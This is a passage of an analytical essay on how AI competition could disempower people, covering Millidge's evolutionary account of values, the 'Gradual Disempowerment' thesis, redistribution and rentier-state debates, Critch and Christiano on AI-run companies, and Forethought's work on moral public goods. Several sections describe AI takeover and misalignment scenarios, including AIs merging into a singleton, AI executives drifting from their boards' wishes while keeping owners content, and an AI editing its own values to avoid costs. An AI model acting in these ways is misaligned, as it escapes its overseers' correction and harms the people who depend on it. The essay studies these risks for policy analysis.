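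A limit based on perplexity alone would leave companies free to compete on techniques it doesn't capture, such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a small example of Bostrom's larger problem. When a rule limits one form of competition, competitors shift to another, so someone has to keep identifying the new form and changing the rule.

The proposals avoid most of the ordinary knowledge problem, because nobody would tell companies what to build or for whom. Amodei's law would provide the enforcement that OpenAI's plan lacks, but only in countries that passed it. One partial remedy comes from climate policy. Jon Hovi and colleagues, whose work Assadi cites, suggest that countries deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose the money if they break it. AI companies could do the same. A deposit would deter a company that hoped for a few months' extra sales, but it would hardly deter one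 that expected to gain control of the world.

Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. If such a body could overrule every government and company, it would be a singleton for this one purpose.

### When competition produces values people would recognize

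All these plans assume that unchecked competition would erode human values. The AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned this assumption in a December 2025 talk at a San Diego workshop on life after AGI. He accepted that if one AI is going to take over, aligning it is all that matters, and that if the alignment succeeds, everyone will have a wonderful life. But he asked what happens if there are trillions of AIs instead.

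He began with plankton. There are a great many kinds, though one might expect a single super-plankton to have wiped out the others, since the ocean looks much the same everywhere and competition in it is fierce. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. And when one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, much as weaker states band together against a strong one.

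Millidge thinks human values came from the same kind of competition. People who cooperated beat people who didn't, so affection and friendship spread. Anger helps because it makes people punish cheats, and curiosity helps them learn. Ideas such as duty and justice came later, as ways for whole societies to keep cooperating. If this is right, AIs that compete with one another might develop something similar.

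A standard game illustrates when traders benefit from cooperating. Suppose two traders each earn 3 per round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5. A trader who has been cheated never trusts that partner again, so cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. Honesty is the better policy if the chance of another round is always more than 50%.

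Millidge lists conditions under which agents would evolve values like ours. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, good communication and a memory of who cheated. Cheating must be possible, or nobody would need a sense of honour. The agents also can't be too clever. People follow rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out every time whether a theft would benefit them. An AI that could work it out might cooperate whenever that benefited it and have no values in the ordinary sense.

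Millidge isn't sure that AIs will meet these conditions. Some may be far stronger than others, they might read each other's minds so well that cheating becomes impossible, and they might merge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send a general who might overthrow him, whereas an AI can send a copy of itself. Millidge therefore thinks the competing AIs might join into larger and larger minds until only one remained. He calls a singleton a fixed point because a world that reaches one is unlikely to leave it.

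He hopes that a singleton formed this way would have better values than one that started from a programmer's mistake, since nobody would join a mind that offered them nothing. One reader pointed out that this doesn't follow. An AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants paper clips. The result would care 99% about paper clips and 1% about staples, which would benefit both AIs but nobody else.

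Other readers objected that Millidge had confused caring about friends with finding them useful. A person who cooperates only for the benefits will betray an ally as soon as the benefits stop, and even quite stupid people drop habits that no longer serve them. Human friendship is more durable because people evolved to care about their friends for the friends' own sake. Evolution might have produced the same cooperation in other ways, and AIs that can copy themselves may not need friends at all.

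This is a strong objection, and it limits what we can conclude from plankton. Diversity is not the same as value, since a million kinds of plankton may contain no happiness. Another reader made the same point about corporations. They have reputations and keep agreements, but if a world contained nothing else, nobody would miss them for their own sake.

Even if AIs came to care about each other, they might not care about people. In the trading game, honesty is the better strategy because a player who is cheated can refuse to trade again, but that refusal is no threat if the player has nothing to sell. Like Buterin, Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AIs, so that people can take part in the AI economy at something like the AIs' speed. He also wants developers to align as many AIs as possible, so that the decent ones can band together against the rest.

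## Gradual disempowerment and the case for shared power with coordination

Even if developers aligned every AI with its owner, people might still end up with nothing to sell. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could be enough for humanity to lose control over its future. In this scenario, machines become the better choice for one role after another, as workers, advisers, artists and even companions, and people lose influence as they lose those roles. Unlike most stories of AI takeover, it requires no sudden grab for power and no AI plotting against people.

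### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers pay wages because they need workers. A government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy and content. A creed that told its followers to stop working would die out with them, so the beliefs that survive are mostly ones that leave people alive and productive. If AIs do the work, fund the state and produce the culture, these pressures to serve people disappear.

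Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't solve the problem, because owners would themselves choose to replace workers with AI. A law firm that keeps its junior staff after its rivals have switched to AI has to charge more and loses clients, so the partners tell their AI to take over the work, and it obeys. Losses of income and political influence may also reinforce each other, since people with less money have less say in politics, and a government that hears less from them does less to protect their incomes. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", has suggested that if millions of unemployed citizens in a democracy spend their time campaigning for a larger share of what AI produces, their country may fall behind one that restricts its citizens' rights.

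*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. A long pause halfway would leave people with considerable bargaining power, especially since manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes. A government can't ignore its electricians while it needs them to keep the data centres running. But this protects electricians much better than accountants, and only until robots can do the electricians' work.

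### Whose wishes prices carry

The argument is especially awkward for Hayek's followers. As Carlsmith pointed out, markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so a hungry person with no money doesn't affect the price of bread. Hayek said a market order serves the separate purposes of everyone who takes part, but for most people, taking part has meant earning a wage.

Suppose people receive 90% of all income, and AI companies that reinvest everything they earn receive the rest. Each group spends a tenth of its income on land, which people use for food and homes and the companies use for data centres and solar panels. The economy then grows 18-fold, and nearly all the growth goes to the companies.

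| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,800 |
| People's income | 90 | 180 |
| People's share of income | 90% | 10% |
| People's share of the land | 90% | 10% |

People's incomes have doubled, so they can buy more of anything that factories can make cheaply. But land costs 18 times as much, so they can afford only one-ninth as much of it as before. Nobody stole anything or misread a price, and the market worked in the way Hayek praised, but it was mostly meeting other buyers' demand.

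AI could also replace people's local knowledge. Hayek's shipper made a living by knowing which steamers were about to sail half empty, and an AI that tracks every steamer would take over his work. Thousands of such AIs, each tracking a different part of the world, might still need prices to coordinate them. So the knowledge problem could be a reason to have many decision-makers instead of a central planner, even in an economy where they are all AIs and people aren't needed.

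### Measuring human influence

The nearest thing to an economic measure is labour's share of income. In the United States, it fell from 66.2% of nonfarm business income at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The next quarter it fell to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Most of the fall came after early 2000, when the share was still 63.9%.

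AI can't explain most of this fall. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so more than half of the fall since 2000 happened before useful chatbots existed. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites economist Gregory Daco's view that even recent productivity gains predate AI. McGeever, in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, points to weaker bargaining power, technology and globalization. Consumer spending still makes up around 70% of American GDP, so people remain the economy's main customers, though the wealthiest may do most of the spending.

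*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) proposes a more direct measure of the "power shift":

*S* = (income from AI labour + income from AI-owned capital) / total income

*S* runs from 0 to 1. The paper gives a formula but no estimate. One drawback is that the formula counts what an AI earns even if a human owner collects the money, so *S* could be close to 1 in a world that a few billionaires controlled completely.

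In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could leave individual users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In one pattern, people asked for word-for-word romantic messages, sent them and came back for the next instruction. Some later regretted it because the messages weren't really theirs.

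The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that different people started leaving ratings.

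Users gave these conversations more approval than average, which counts against Krier's hope that customers will abandon agents that serve them poorly. But the study looked at single conversations, so it doesn't show that people as a whole are losing control of companies or governments. Nobody seems to have a good measure of that yet.

### Whether redistribution would last

Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, nearly all voters would want redistribution to avoid starving, and a democratic government could give ordinary people as much of the economy's income as it liked. Ordinary people would then remain the main customers, and AIs would keep producing what those customers wanted. In the land example, taking 80% of total income from the companies and giving it to people would restore people's share of the land.

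There would be enough money to compensate the workers who lose out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy where AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others', and how heavily the government must tax the winners to leave nobody worse off. The required rate starts at zero, rises, and eventually falls. Invented figures show why. Suppose the two groups are the same size and everyone starts out earning 100.

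| Winners' wage | Losers' wage | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 130 | 80 | 15% |
| 300 | 50 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 8% |

The losers can never lose more than 100, while the winners' wages keep growing. The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, and it still includes human winners to tax. With full automation, the government would have to tax the owners of AI instead.

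People who lose their jobs may not vote for this, though. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers support right-wing populists when they would gain financially from redistribution, and looks for an explanation in what work gives people besides money. Hunger would probably make people focus on their financial interest, but a government could prevent hunger with a very small share of a very large economy.

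Redistribution would also make Hayek's decentralized order depend on a central decision about who has money to spend. People's wishes would affect prices only through a budget that the government sets.

That decision might not hold once voters had lost their other sources of power. Suppose the owners of AI pay 40 a year to everybody else. While they need workers, a general strike would cost them 60, so they are better off paying. Once AI does all the work, a strike costs them nothing, and only the law keeps them from saving 40 a year by ending the payments. Goldstein and Salib call heavy taxation of a small, productive minority "a stable equilibrium within democracy", but that stability depends on democracy lasting. They concede elsewhere in the paper that if the risk of revolution fell to zero, elites would have no special incentive to redistribute.

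Pensioners are the best evidence for the optimistic view. They can hardly strike, but they vote, and democracies have paid their pensions for generations. However, like Hanson's retirees, they depend on workers who expect to grow old themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Redistribution could probably survive the end of human labour if elections still decided who controlled the police and the army, but it wouldn't protect those elections.

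### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. They compare it with "rentier states", which live on income from resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the tokens that AI models process, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has given most citizens a fairly comfortable life. But those two countries illustrate the warning better than examples of poverty would, because their citizens receive money and public services yet can't vote their rulers out.

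Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails. It draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi's analysis of states that live on *external* rents, meaning income from abroad that a handful of people can collect. But AI profits would come from production at home, so the government would need the cooperation of the citizens who owned the AIs. If those citizens refused to pay tax or shut down production, the government would lose revenue, as it does in a strike.

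This is right about Beblawi, but it protects only the owners. The government has to listen to most households if most of them own some AI, but only to four companies if those four own nearly all of it. Human labour is naturally spread out because nobody can accumulate other people's capacity to work, whereas ownership of capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI is even more so. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could easily expropriate a company that owned everything. Perhaps they could, but then people would again be relying on their votes for protection, and the comparison with strikes would add nothing to the argument.

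They also point out that redistribution would spread ownership. Timing matters because early redistribution creates millions of owners with the power to defend it, while late redistribution has few defenders. *Position* similarly calls for its tax to be in place before governments lose their reason to pass one. But a later government might find it easier to repeal a tax than to confiscate shares from millions of people.

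Goldstein and Salib also cite Norway, whose government remains responsive despite its oil wealth. But Norway was already a democracy when drillers struck oil there in 1969, and it still needs its nurses, engineers and taxpayers, so its history doesn't show that a democracy can survive having no need for its people. A country with no AI industry of its own might live on payments from abroad, which is very close to what Beblawi described.

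### Losing power to machines or to a few people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but argues that the income would by default go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have their AIs invest it for them. If AIs earned wages themselves, those wages might fall to the cost of running the AIs because they are so easy to copy, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people. He guesses that *everyone* losing power even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He doesn't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and companies would lose control if they had truthful superintelligent advisers.

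Kulveit doubts that those with formal control keep actual control. For example, the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king lost his say over it long ago. A reader objected that this was not a quiet process, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AIs would obey. If they obey the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving whatever the AIs draft, and if they obey the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship.

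Davidson is more convincing about *total* disempowerment, but his argument offers little comfort to people outside the small group. A defender of the paper noted that a worker who loses her savings can earn more money, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lives on capital or transfers, everyone is as vulnerable as the pensioner. Competition could then produce the concentration of power that critics of a dominant AI fear, even if no AI becomes dominant.

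### Critch and Christiano on aligned companies

Two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, had already argued in 2021 about whether competition among aligned AIs could end badly for everyone. In Critch's story, companies hand their management to AI. At first each automated chief executive checks in regularly with its board, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. It warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Automated firms in mining, construction and energy increasingly trade with one another, and eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

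Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would do this. It could automate everything, compete as hard as any rival and still pay the proceeds to its shareholders, who presumably want to survive. He considers an AI a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. On this view, the remedy is better alignment, and the failure to bargain matters less.

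Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a good warning if small errors accumulate uncorrected. If the board corrects the course after every thousand decisions, the figure never falls below about 0.90. The regular meetings therefore keep the company on course, and in Critch's story competition ends them.

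Another participant in the discussion suggested that the dispute depends on how much effort these check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and competition causes most of the harm. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better. Developers could measure this effort, so this is one of the easier questions in the debate to answer.

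Carl Shulman added that governments would probably step in. The United States, its allies and China have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and they are few enough to bargain with one another. Critch still put the chance that a race between rival societies would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. These were guesses, but they show that someone can reject a dominant AI and still fear competition more.

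### Sharing power without fragmenting it

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which Davidson co-wrote, recommends a position between the two camps, spreading power widely, as the critics of a dominant AI want, but keeping governments that can make people pay for things they agree on. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Nobody can be kept from enjoying it, so each person would prefer that others pay for it.

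Suppose 1,000 owners each value a dollar spent on such a good at one cent. An owner who pays alone gives up a dollar for something worth a cent to him, so nobody pays. If they all give a dollar, the good receives $1,000, which is worth $10 to each owner, a net gain of $9. But an owner who holds back while the other 999 pay gains $9.99, so each has a reason to hold back. The next table shows how the result depends on how power is divided, assuming each government can tax only its own members.

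| Who decides | Value to each payer per dollar paid | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | 1 cent | No |
| 1,000 owners, each alone | 1 cent | No |
| 20 governments of 50 owners | 50 cents | No |
| 2 governments of 500 owners | $5 | Yes |
| 1 government of 1,000 owners | $10 | Yes |

The dictator doesn't pay because there is nobody to share the cost with, and the small governments don't pay because too much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Two large governments would each pay without any agreement between them, and everyone would then get the full $10. So the arrangement needs more than one government, and each has to be large enough.

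Forethought works through a similar example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person wants some basic goods and values simulations of themselves quite highly. Each also values a good that everybody shares, but only one five-billionth as much as the simulations.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
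| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If this is right, a good future is possible even if few people are very altruistic. People who care only slightly about others could still spend nearly everything on shared goals, provided that enough of them had a say and could bind one another to contribute.

The first requirement is agreement about the good. If only 80 of the 1,000 owners cared about it and each paid a dollar, each would get only 80 cents of benefit, so they would be right not to pay. If 300 cared, they would gain by each paying a dollar. Taxing all 1,000 a dollar would benefit those 300 even more, but the other 700 would each lose a dollar for something they didn't want. The government can't tell how much people care from prices, because nobody has to buy the good to benefit from it. It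 has to rely on votes, which are a poor measure of how strongly people want something.

The second requirement is a way to bind people who would rather not pay. Forethought hoped at first that voluntary contracts would be enough, since superintelligent AI should make deals easy to reach and promises credible. But if a contract takes effect only when every owner signs, one stubborn or confused person can stop it. If 900 signatures are enough, each owner has a reason to leave the signing to others, because a signature that decides the outcome brings its owner $9 for $1, while an unnecessary one wastes the dollar. The more likely the contract looks to succeed, the weaker the reason to sign. If each of the others has a 95% chance of signing, the chance that one owner's signature decides the outcome is less than one in a billion.

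Advanced technology might make this worse. An AI, or a person who could edit their own mind, might stop caring about the public good to avoid being asked to pay for it, and if everyone did this, nobody would fund it. Forethought therefore prefers taxation for now. But a government that can tax every owner is powerful, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would stay accountable to people whose work it no longer needed.

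The case for spreading power also depends on what people want. Suppose everybody wants private goods up to $1 million and would spend anything above that on the shared good. One person with $10 billion would spend $9.999 billion on the shared good, while 1,000 people with $10 million each would spend a total of $9 billion. People today seem to spend a fairly fixed fraction of their money on good causes, however much a dollar achieves, and in that case neither coordination nor the division of wealth makes a difference. Forethought says it is very unsure what people's preferences will look like.

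People might also agree on the wrong things, such as pooling their money to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave vast regions of space empty. And they may prefer agreements within a smaller group to agreements among everyone. Someone who values a benefit to her own country 100 times as much as one to humanity would do better to pool her money with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.
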